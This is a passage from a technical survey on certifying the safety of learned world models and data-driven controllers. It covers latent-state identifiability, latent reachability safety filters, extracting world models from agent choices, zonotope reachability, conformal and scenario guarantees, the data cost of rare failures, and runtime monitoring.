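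Schmidt and colleagues also trained on 71 chaotic systems, again with scrambled observations. As they increased the random noise in the systems' motion, which acted as excitation, the median R² for recovering the true state by a linear map plus a constant rose from about 0.8 to 0.98.

In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) use variation between environments. They filmed simulated pendulums and carts with different masses, lengths and damping. Their model infers these properties from a few example films of a system, then predicts how a new film of the same system will continue. They proved that enough sufficiently different environments identify the latent state, the environment's properties and the dynamics together, although the recovered variables may be in a different order and each may be on a stretched scale. For d properties, this takes at least 2d + 1 environments.

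In tests, the correlation between Meta-iLaD's inferred values and the true values was between 0.97 and 1.00, even for physical properties outside the training range. The best comparable method also recovered the states when it was given the whole video, but when it had to predict, its estimates of the environment's properties correlated with the true values at only 0.02 and 0.16. On recordings of people walking, Meta-iLaD's prediction error was about four times as large for a person not in its training data as for familiar ones, but still lower than the other methods' errors. Meta-iLaD needs several recordings from each environment, and its equations have no input for actions, so the theorem does not cover the choice between policies.

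### Finding the unsafe region

Suppose training has gone perfectly and the representation is a rotated copy of the true state. The rotation doesn't matter for some purposes, such as planning toward a goal given as an image, because the goal image passes through the same encoder and rotation preserves all distances. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in the representation is then as good as planning in the true state, provided that the costs do not change under rotation. Few safety limits are unchanged by rotation. A limit such as "the arm must not cross this line" depends on a particular direction, and the verifier has no information about where that direction points in the learned coordinates.

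Suppose one latent variable must stay below 3 standard deviations. In the representation, the boundary of this limit is a flat surface at distance 3 from the centre, whose orientation is unknown. The only region safe for every possible rotation is the ball of radius 3 around the centre. With two latent variables, the true system breaks the limit 0.13% of the time but is outside the ball 1.1% of the time. It is outside the ball 53% of the time with ten variables and almost always with LeWorldModel's 192 coordinates, so a verifier without further information could approve almost nothing.

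Labelled states solve this. If someone measures the restricted variable exactly in d suitably different frames, where d is the number of latent variables, those values determine the direction of the boundary. The frames can all show safe situations, because the same rotation applies to safe and unsafe states. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 true states to fit the rotation when they evaluated their models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that LeWorldModel planned better when they measured the distance to the goal in decoded physical units, which required labelled states from the simulator.

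Safe examples are much less informative when the encoder is imperfect. The theorems bound the average squared error over the recorded states, few of which are unsafe. If 0.13% of the states are unsafe, an average squared error of 0.01 allows an error of about 2.7 standard deviations in every unsafe state, nearly the whole distance from the centre to the boundary. To rule out such errors, an engineer has to check the encoder on labelled states near and beyond the boundary.

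Robotics researchers usually skip the rotation and learn the unsafe region directly. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier learns from labelled images which representations count as failures. A second network then learns a value V for each representation, using the rule

V(now) = min( margin now, the best V that any action can reach next )

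where the margin is negative in the failure region. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, a negative V means that the system will fail whatever it does. At run time, a filter overrides actions that would bring V too low. The representation had 544 dimensions in one of the experiments, too many for an exact calculation, so reinforcement learning approximates V and the result is not a proof.

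This approach can handle failures that are hard to express as a limit on a measured quantity, such as spilling a drink or toppling a stack of blocks. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure at run time with a single image. A state then counts as unsafe if its representation is similar enough to the image's, based on a threshold that the developers calibrate beforehand. This test is reliable only if the encoder keeps the representations of dangerous and harmless states distinct, which is the second condition for a faithful model.

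The world model must also correctly predict how the system enters the failure region, though its training data may contain no examples of this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies an example in which the training images never show the robot entering the region it must avoid. Engineers can fill this gap by staging spills and falling blocks in a laboratory, but for collisions between cars and pedestrians they would have to use dummies or a simulator.

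## A world model read out of an agent's behaviour

The methods so far all fit a model to recorded observations. Another proposal is to train a capable agent first and then infer from its choices how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible in principle. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. Richens and colleagues suggest using models extracted this way in safety proposals like guaranteed safe AI, because agents may become competent in environments that nobody knows how to model.

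### Either-or questions

The theorem applies to environments with at least two actions and finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. For example, a warehouse robot might tip over with probability P whenever it drives down a certain ramp, and somebody then sets it upright.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring a state or an action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal may instead have several sequences, of which the agent needs to complete only one. An agent has failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and d is 10%, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

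To find P, an investigator gives the robot a choice between two goals. One is to sound its horn, then drive down the ramp ten times and tip over at most k times. The other is to flash its lights, then drive down the ramp ten times and tip over more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, so the investigator can stop it there and offer the choice again with a different k.

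Suppose P is 30%. The chance of tipping over at most twice in ten descents is 38%, and the chance of at most three times is 65%. A perfect agent therefore flashes its lights for k = 0, 1 and 2 and sounds its horn from k = 3 onwards. The switch occurs at the median number of falls, which gives an estimate of 3/10. (Any P between about 26% and 35% would produce the same answers.)

An imperfect agent's choice shows only that the chosen option is at least 1 − d times as likely as the other. With d = 20%, the switch can occur anywhere between roughly the 44th and the 56th percentile of the number of falls. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far such a point can be from the average. A question about N descents has depth 2N + 1, because each descent takes two sub-goals and the horn or lights take one. Richens and colleagues conclude that the error in P is at most

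√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The same procedure works for every combination of state, action and next state, and needs no access to the agent's internal workings.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at every single-step goal, meaning any goal about the state right after its first action, and its choices can still reveal no bound on any transition probability. If a robot with such goals prefers one ramp to another, the first may be safer, but both could be very safe or very dangerous. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

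### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of 500 to 10,000 random steps. Each agent fitted a model to its recording and used the model to plan, but the procedure was given only the agent's choices.

| Training steps | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 200 | Up to depth 600 |
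|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Even so, the average error fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This is encouraging, because no real agent will be competent at every goal.

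However, asking deeper questions soon stopped helping. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent trained on 500 steps had tried each about five times on average. Its own model was therefore inaccurate, and the procedure recovered the inaccuracies too.

Extraction therefore cannot replace missing data. Suppose two environments would have produced the same training data but differ in some transition probability P by more than the two error bounds combined. The same trained agent would give the same answers in both, so it cannot meet the failure rate in both. Only new tests in the real environment can show which one it is competent in. In the combination lock, for example, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, for which the error bound is zero. The code could therefore be extracted from an agent that met the theorem's condition, but an agent cannot meet that condition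 without already having the code.

### Rare transitions

Suppose the robot tips over on one descent in a thousand, so P = 0.001. For a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the error bound is √(2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 100), or about 0.0045, which is more than four times P. Reducing the bound to 0.0001, a tenth of P, requires goals of depth nearly 200,000.

A verifier knows only the agent's answers, not P, so it cannot calculate this bound. When asked about N descents, a perfect agent will bet on no falls as long as (1 − P)^N is at least one half, and the procedure then estimates P as zero.

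| Goal depth | Descents per question | Error bound for P = 0.001 | Largest P estimated as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.0045 | 1.4% |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.00045 | 0.014% |
| 200,001 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0007% |

At depth 101, the extracted model therefore predicts that the robot never tips over. The real robot has a 63% chance of tipping over at least once in 1,000 descents. A cautious verifier would use the upper limit of 1.4% per descent, but that allows for up to 14 expected falls in 1,000 descents, too many for a useful certificate.

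The formula's bound is looser than necessary for a perfect agent. The median number of falls is always within one of the average, so the error is at most 1/N, and 10,000 descents (a depth of about 20,000) are enough for an error of 0.0001. That is still far more than anybody is likely to test. The formula's bound equals the standard error of an estimate from watching N real descents. Asking the agent questions avoids the descents, but still requires grounds for believing that it would answer correctly.

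Competence at ordinary goals does not show that an agent has learned improbable transitions. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with a limited goal depth or a non-zero failure rate need not learn them. If a goal requires fifty descents without a fall, a robot that ignores the risk still succeeds 95.1% of the time, which is within a permitted failure rate of 5%. The theorem avoids this problem by also requiring competence at goals such as tipping over more than three times, which few developers would train or test for.

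The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover irreversible accidents. If a fall destroys the robot, the robot cannot get back to the top of the ramp, and the theorem does not apply to the fall, which is the transition that matters most for safety.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler questions are enough. These questions compare a run of consecutive falls with a run of consecutive safe descents, and the guaranteed error shrinks as (log n)/n. But they don't make rare events easier to detect. A perfect agent prefers one fall to N safe descents only when the probability of a fall, P, exceeds (1 − P)^N. For P = 0.001, that takes about 6,900 descents, whereas the original questions can distinguish this P from zero starting at 693 descents.

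### Certifying one transition at a time

The original bound guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model for any failure rate below 100%, if the goals are deep enough. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is of little practical use. An imperfect agent that chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, without remembering earlier steps, cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% at every depth.

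In the proof, the agent repeats a goal at which it falls short, so the shortfall compounds. If the agent succeeds 99% as often as the best policy, over 69 repetitions it succeeds less than half as often. Even small shortfalls matter at the depths that rare events require. Over 100,000 descents, a shortfall of one in 100,000 per descent compounds to a failure rate of 63%, which widens the original error bound by a factor of 1.6. If the shortfall is one in 10,000, the factor is about 150.

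Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions. They use goals whose best achievable success depends on only one transition probability, and require the agent to be competent only at those. Each question offers a choice between exactly r occurrences of the transition in N attempts and exactly r + 1. The first is more likely when P is below (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the point where the agent switches locates P between two neighbouring fractions. If d is less than one half, the error is at most

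1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2d)) + P(1 − P)·d/(1 − 2d)

For P = 0.5, d = 1% and 100 attempts, this is 0.0076, compared with 0.050 from the earlier bound. For the robot's ramp and a perfect agent, getting the error down to 0.0001 now requires a depth of about 10,000.

The second term does not shrink as N grows, because neighbouring counts are almost equally likely and a slightly imperfect agent may choose either. With P = 0.5 and d = 10%, the earlier bound is the tighter of the two above about 250 attempts.

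The certification algorithm needs the true P as an input. It calculates which values of P are consistent with the agent's choices at the given failure rate, and issues a certificate if the true value is among them. Lu and colleagues argue that a simulator, logged data or a targeted experiment can often supply P or a good estimate of it. They also emphasise that only certification needs P, while the estimate read out of the agent's behaviour uses its choices alone. Their aim is to audit the agent rather than reconstruct the environment.

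This seriously restricts a verifier that needs a world model. Anyone who knows P can put it straight into the model and find the agent's error by subtraction, so the certificate adds nothing to what is known about the environment. If P comes from an experiment, all the earlier limits on data apply. Measuring the robot's risk of tipping over to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 descents.

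The algorithm is more useful for deciding where to rely on an agent. A developer with a trusted simulator could find the transitions the agent handles well and restrict it to tasks that depend on them. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door on certified transitions, and the agent consistently found near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper on uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. But, as with simulated driving data, the result by itself covers only the simulator. The algorithm also uses only the agent's first action on each question, so it doesn't test whether the agent can carry out its plan.

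In the main experiment, with 20 states and agents trained on 4,000 random steps, few transitions passed the strictest test. With d = 1%, 26% of transitions passed for 25 attempts and 3.2% for 400. With d = 15%, 54% passed for 25 attempts and 35% for 400. The experiment included only transitions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, so it provides no evidence about rare ones.

An incompetent agent's behaviour can be misleading. Suppose the robot takes a ramp where it tips over 30% of the time, although a level corridor leads to the same place. An observer who assumes that the robot is competent will conclude that the ramp is safe. Lu and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent's true failure rate on a set of goals is more than g, a model in which its failure rate is only d must be wrong about some transition. When the best policy would succeed with probability s, one such model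 is wrong about a single transition by more than (g − d)·s/((2 − d)·n). With g = 50%, d = 10%, s = 90% and n = 10, this is about 0.019. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is competent in the real environment or only in the wrong model.

### Causal models and distribution shifts

Transition probabilities do not always show which variable causes which. If ice forms on a road and a warning lamp lights up in the same time step, the same probabilities may fit both a model in which the ice triggers the lamp and one in which the lamp's heat affects the ice. The difference matters when somebody switches the lamp off, because only in the second model would that affect the ice.

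An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers this kind of knowledge. It applies to an agent that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment (distribution shifts). The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The changes are local interventions, each of which alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and random mixtures of these interventions.

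Suppose an agent decides whether to close a road. Closing it costs 1 unit and leaving it open when there is ice costs 10, so a perfect agent closes the road whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. An investigator tells the agent that somebody will ice the road with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent starts closing the road at q = 5%, the natural chance of ice, p, satisfies 0.05 + 0.95p = 0.1, so p is about 5.3%. The investigator can then add an intervention on another variable, such as bursting a water pipe. If this changes the value of q at which the agent starts closing the road, the pipe affects the ice.

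Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of this kind, optimal decisions under every such mixture determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence the agent's success, including variables the agent cannot observe. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the loss, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Omitting a weak link is a safety problem for the same reason as omitting a rare transition.

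The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment, which is hard to test outside a simulator. It also covers only tasks where the decision does not affect the environment's variables, such as classification. The road closure qualifies because closing the road doesn't change the ice, but the theorem doesn't cover steering a car. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend to tasks where the decision does affect the environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), appears from its title to provide this extension.

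They also note that training an agent on many environments does not guarantee that it will learn a causal model. If the causal model is not identifiable from the training data, the agent cannot learn it and will not generalise.

### Hidden states and the agent's beliefs

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent cannot observe the whole state. Cifuentes extended the theorem to this case, and to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options has a failure rate of at most one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about P. The extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because with unlimited time an agent that moves at random will eventually make the required attempts, so only its first choice depends on knowing P.

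This works because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. When all states look the same, for instance, an investigator can learn nothing about those probabilities from the agent's policy. It is an open question which transitions an investigator could recover in less extreme cases. Robots with cameras are usually trained and tested on what their sensors record, so goals that refer to observations are probably more realistic. Cifuentes also warns that the result may fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly, since moving at random would no longer be good enough.

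The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about the information in a policy. It doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or what the agent believes. An agent may know its environment well but plan badly, and its choices would then reflect only part of what it knows. Examining the network's internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network, might recover more of that knowledge.

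The same procedure can recover an agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues replace the assumption that the agent succeeds in the real environment with the assumption that it acts nearly optimally by its own model. The questions, the calculation and the error bound stay the same, but the result now describes the agent's model, which may be wrong. A robot that wrongly believes the ramp is safe gives the same answers as a competent robot on a safe ramp. To use the extracted model in a safety proof, a verifier needs separate evidence that the agent is competent in the real environment, including at goals that involve rare and dangerous transitions.

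## Safety certificates computed from recorded data

When the data don't determine which model is true, a verifier can check every model that fits them. Control engineers call this approach set-membership identification. It requires a bound on the noise, but given one, even two observations can support a proof that holds for all future time.

### Two observations and a noise bound

Suppose that a system follows

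x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

where a is unknown and w never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, and that x must stay below 1.15. An engineer sees x go from 1 to 0.9. Since 0.9 = a + w, a lies between 0.8 and 1.0. From x = 1, the worst case is a = 1.0 with noise of +0.1 at every step, which gives 1.1 and then 1.2, so the engineer cannot exclude a violation at the second step.

The engineer then sees x go from 2 to 1.7. Since 1.7 = 2a + w, a lies between 0.8 and 0.9. From x = 1, the next state is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, and the same bound holds at every later step. The specification therefore always holds, although a could still be anything from 0.8 to 0.9.

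The second observation narrows the range of a more because the noise is smaller relative to the state, but it starts at x = 2, far above the limit of 1.15. An engineer who has to stay below that limit during the experiment can repeat the step from x = 1 and wait for noise that lowers the upper bound on a. The proof works once that bound falls to about 0.913. If a is really 0.85 and the noise is spread evenly over its range, ten such steps are enough with 98% probability. If the noise is really never larger than 0.03, the bound can't fall that far, however many times the step is repeated.

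The proof depends on the noise bound. If the noise can reach 0.15, the two observations show only that a lies between 0.775 and 0.925, and x can exceed 1.15 at the third step.

### Reachable sets from data

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) extends this calculation to systems with many states and inputs. It represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by its own weight between −1 and 1. The interval from 0.8 to 0.9 is a zonotope with centre 0.85 and one generator, 0.05. In a plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. Computers can quickly add zonotopes and multiply them by matrices, and the results are also zonotopes.

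For a linear system x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), the basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Write the recorded states and inputs as the columns of a matrix D, and the states that followed them as the columns of a matrix X.
2. From the noise bound, form the set W of all noise matrices that the recording could contain.
3. Every consistent model satisfies [A B]·D = X − (some matrix in W). Multiplying by a right inverse of D gives a set that contains all these models. The inverse exists only if the rows of D are independent, which is an excitation condition.
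4. Start from the set of possible initial states. At each time step, multiply the current states and the allowed inputs by every model in the set, and add the noise.

Alanwar and colleagues proved that the resulting sets contain every state the true system can reach, provided that the system is linear and the noise bound is correct.

The sets can be larger than necessary. For the two observations above, the standard right inverse puts a between 0.80 and 0.92. This range is too wide because the calculation lets the noise in each observation take its worst value independently, including combinations that no single a could have produced. With a = 0.92, x can pass 1.15 at the eleventh step, so the permanent guarantee no longer holds. A second algorithm from the same paper excludes the impossible combinations and brings the range back to between 0.8 and 0.9. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis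 with Optimal Input Design* (2026) points out that the choice of right inverse also matters. In this example, a right inverse that uses only the second observation also puts a between 0.8 and 0.9.

Alanwar and colleagues' main test system had five states and one input, with 30 recorded transitions as data. The basic algorithm took about 8 milliseconds and the more exact one about 12 seconds.

Uncertainty about the model also compounds from step to step. According to *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), a model set with g generators multiplies the number of generators in the reachable set by at least 1 + g at every step. With 30 generators in the model set, six generators for the initial states and inputs become more than 170 million after five steps. Software therefore replaces each zonotope with a simpler, larger one.

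Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, measured the growth on the same five-state system with independent noise in every state. From the first step to the fifth, 0.2 seconds later, the volume of the sets grew by a factor of 3.1 million, or about 20 in each dimension. Using 200 recordings instead of 30 reduced the final volume by only 16%.

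### Nonlinear systems and moving cars

When Alanwar and colleagues applied the linear algorithm to a simulated chemical reactor, which is nonlinear, the computed sets failed to contain the true ones. For nonlinear systems, they fit a linear model and add two margins, one for the largest misfit at the recorded points and one for the gaps between those points. The second margin uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state and input. If every point the system will visit lies within a distance r of a recorded point, the state that follows it differs from the state that followed the recorded point by at most L·r, apart from noise.

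With a valid Lipschitz constant L, the guarantee is deterministic. Random sampling alone gives only a probabilistic guarantee, even for a system without noise, according to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). But the deterministic guarantee requires a lot of data. If L = 2 and the verifier can tolerate an error of 0.1, every point visited must be within 0.05 of a recorded point. With five state and input variables in total, each ranging from 0 to 1, this takes at least 100,000 recorded points, and with ten variables it takes at least ten billion. The data also cannot provide L. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating it from the steepest slope between recorded points, but without noise that slope can never exceed the true L and may be much lower.

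They also tested the method on a small robot car, using recordings from earlier drives. The inputs were steering angle and velocity, and the output was the car's position in two coordinates. The assumed noise bound of 0.05 makes every set at least 0.1 wide in each coordinate. The sets, which predicted only one step ahead, enclosed the car's true path.

In *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025) predicted the position and heading of another model car three steps ahead. Their noise bound was 0.0005, so the sets could be as narrow as 0.001. When they put a 2-kilogram load on the car, the sets computed by the earlier method no longer contained the true ones, because the old data had been recorded without the load. Their method updates the model set with every new measurement, and its sets still contained the true ones.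 But it assumes a limit on how much the system can change from one step to the next.

### Learning the noise from data

Engineers often don't know the noise bound, and Gaussian noise has none. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the noise as a bounded part plus a Gaussian part. The method starts with a cautious guess at both and uses the data to shrink it. It treats the noise during the recording, which is fixed but unknown, separately from future noise. The data restrict the recorded noise directly, because it must be consistent with the observed trajectory, but they only provide examples of what future noise might be like. The refined noise set always lies inside the original guess, so the method cannot correct a guess that was too small.

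In numerical examples, the refinement shrank both the set of consistent models and the reachable sets. However, the basic guarantee weakens with every step, like the per-step bound of Dalrymple and colleagues. If confidence is 99% at each step, it is only 36% over 100 steps.

### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

The scenario approach does not need a noise model. It fits the smallest set of a chosen shape to N sampled outcomes, such as the final states of N test runs. With confidence 1 − β, a new outcome then falls outside the set with probability at most ε. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the condition for convex problems. If the shape has d adjustable numbers and the fit keeps all the samples, the condition is

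P(at most d − 1 successes in N trials, each with probability ε) ≤ β

An interval has two adjustable numbers, so it takes 93 samples for ε = β = 5%. A five-dimensional box has ten, so it takes 311.

Conformal prediction instead puts a margin around an existing model. Huang and colleagues first fit a linear model to training trajectories. They then run the model along each of n further trajectories, called calibration trajectories, and record its largest error in standard deviations. One of the largest of these scores becomes the margin around all later predictions. The guarantee has the same two levels as the scenario approach and requires

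(1 − ε)^n ≤ β

For ε = β = 5%, this gives n = 59. The number does not depend on trajectory length, because each trajectory contributes only one score.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, coverage is below the target for 44% of calibration sets. They avoid this by using the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest, which increases the volume of the resulting sets by 27%.

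Engineers can also test a finished set on fresh data, which statisticians call the holdout method. Dietrich and colleagues show that this gives a tighter bound than conformal prediction when both use the observed number of violations. If 1,000 test runs all stay inside the set, the holdout bound on the probability of leaving it is 0.30% at 95% confidence, while the conformal bound is 0.99%. The conformal bound is looser because its error rate has to be fixed in advance, so choosing the rate from the result requires a correction for every violation count that could have occurred.

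All these guarantees assume that the test runs are independent and come from the same distribution as future runs, except that basic conformal prediction needs only exchangeability (the order of the runs carries no information). *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites extensions to single trajectories with correlated data and to distributions that shift during operation. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) raises the separate problem that a set can contain most of the probability and still be a poor approximation of the reachable set. If the system rarely visits the region next to a hazard, a set with 95% coverage can leave out that whole region.

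### Changing the controller

A new controller changes the distribution of future runs. Huang and colleagues compared their method with two others that calibrate the set of states directly instead of the prediction error. They calibrated all three on random inputs and aimed for 95% coverage.

| Test runs | Calibrated prediction error | Calibrated states, with a model | Calibrated states, no model |
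|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the calibration runs | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners of the initial set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start, constant extreme input | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The first method did better because a new controller affects its prediction errors only through errors in A and B, while the noise stays the same. It also produced sets about six times as large. To turn this robustness into a guarantee, the verifier needs to bound how far the errors in A and B can move the predictions under any allowed input, then widen the margin by twice that bound. Huang and colleagues leave computing such a bound from data to future work. No such bound exists without prior knowledge if the data were recorded under a controller that always ties the input to the state, as the chemical vessel's does.

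*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal margins to a learned nonlinear model at each time step and checks the resulting sets with software for verifying neural networks. Its bound accounts for the uncertain starting state, the model's errors and the limited number of test runs.

### Gaussian processes and interval Markov models

Gaussian process regression predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and attaches a standard deviation s(x) to its prediction m(x) at each point. To turn this into a guarantee about a fixed function f, the verifier needs a limit B on the function's norm, which measures how large and how wiggly it is relative to a chosen similarity function, the kernel. With exact measurements,

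|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B·s(x)

For noisy measurements, *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves a similar bound that holds everywhere at once with a chosen probability. It replaces B with a larger number that depends on the noise, that probability and how much the measurements can reveal.

For a standard kernel with a length scale of 1, a single exact measurement and B = 2, the upper bound on the error is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 from the measurement and almost 2 at a distance of 2. If the true B is 10, both bounds are five times as large. Measurements can give a lower limit on B, because the function has to bend enough to pass through them, but not an upper limit, because the function may have a narrow spike between them.

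In systems with finitely many states, an engineer can count how often each transition occurred and calculate a confidence interval for its probability. An interval Markov model uses these intervals instead of exact probabilities, and a verifier assumes the worst values within them at every step. If none of N attempts led to a fall, the probability of a fall is at most 1 − β^(1/N) with confidence 1 − β. For the warehouse robot of the last section, 1,000 recorded descents without a fall give an upper limit of 0.3% per descent with 95% confidence. The chance of at least one fall in 100 further descents can then be as high as 26%. If the model has 100 such intervals and all must hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.95%, and the upper limit for 100 descents rises to 53%.

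These intervals are valid only if the state contains everything relevant, such as the wear on the robot's wheels. If an engineer has divided a continuous system into cells, the verifier also needs a limit on how much behaviour can vary within a cell, such as a Lipschitz constant.

### The cost of rare failures

If a system fails each trial with probability p, it passes N independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, N must be large enough to bring (1 − p)^N down to 5% or less, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a per-step error of p = 0.00001, and the exact number of trials is then 299,572. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 474,000. Conformal prediction needs the same 299,572 calibration runs for ε = 0.00001 because it has the same condition.

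*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a self-driving system would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the system's fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Any software update changes the system under test, so strictly speaking the miles driven before the update no longer count.

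A large test can contain few independent trials. Suppose a drone makes eight test flights, and all 10,000 recorded positions fall inside its computed reachable sets. Positions from the same flight share a drone, battery and air. If only whole flights count as independent, eight successes give 95% confidence only that fewer than about a third of flights would leave the sets.

The set-membership proof needed only two observations because the noise bound had already excluded rare shocks. If the bound itself comes from data, many more observations are needed. Showing that the noise exceeds 0.1 in fewer than one step in 100,000 takes about 300,000 steps without noise above 0.1, and even this would not prove that the noise never exceeds it. A bound based on physics, such as the maximum force of a motor, can require less data.

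Engineers can find failures faster by choosing which trials to run. Musavi developed an optimisation method for checking unknown systems that combine continuous states with discrete modes. Any failure such a search finds refutes the safety claim. If it finds none, the 3/p rule does not apply, because the trials were not drawn from the same distribution as future runs. The engineer then again needs an assumption about how smoothly outcomes vary between trials.

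### Refuting a model

*A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) studies when a recording contradicts a model that comes with a noise bound and an allowed range of modelling error. The recording contradicts the model if no combination of noise and modelling error within those limits could have produced it. For some important classes of models, the paper reduces this question to an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Another recording may still refute a model that passes, and many other models pass too, so engineers call the test model invalidation rather than validation.

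If the engineer in the first example had assumed a noise bound of 0.02, the step from 1 to 0.9 would put *a* between 0.88 and 0.92, and the step from 2 to 1.7 would put it between 0.84 and 0.86. No value satisfies both, so the model and this bound cannot both be correct. The same is true for every bound below about 0.033, but the data are consistent with every bound above it. The data therefore give no way to choose between a bound of 0.1, under which the system is provably safe, and one of 0.15, under which it is not.

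*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that such bounds are rarely easy to justify in advance. The set of consistent models grows if the bounds are too wide and can be empty if they are too narrow. The paper describes reachset-conformant identification, which adds enough uncertainty to a model for its reachable sets to contain every recorded trajectory. In the example, the smallest sufficient noise bound is 0.033, which fixes a at 0.867. This bound gives the strongest safety proof of any bound consistent with the data, but it is also the one that a new observation is most likely to refute.

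According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), safety proofs based on a model's reachable sets also hold for the real system if those sets contain all of the system's outputs at every time step. Alanwar and colleagues point out that sets containing every recorded output are not guaranteed to contain new ones. The scenario approach can bound the probability that a new output falls outside the sets if the recordings are independent and representative.

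### Monitoring a certified system

A monitor repeats the invalidation test during operation. In the example, every consistent model predicts that the next state will lie between 0.8x − 0.1 and 0.9x + 0.1 for positive x, so the monitor raises an alarm if the measured state falls outside that range. This can detect a change in the system, such as a different load on the model car, that no earlier recording could have shown.

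Suppose that a fault raises a to 1.2. At x = 0.1, the monitor detects the fault only if the noise exceeds 0.07, because the models' predictions differ little when the state is small. Above x = 0.67, it always detects the fault at the next step. If the fault occurs while x is below 0.875, the alarm comes before x reaches 1.15, though a backup controller may then have only one step to act. If the fault occurs at x = 1, the next state can be as high as 1.3, and the alarm comes at the same time as the violation. The safety proof allows x to stay at 1 indefinitely, so it does not guarantee enough margin for the monitor to raise the alarm before a violation. The verifier would have to prove a stricter limit on normal operation, which might require a better model.

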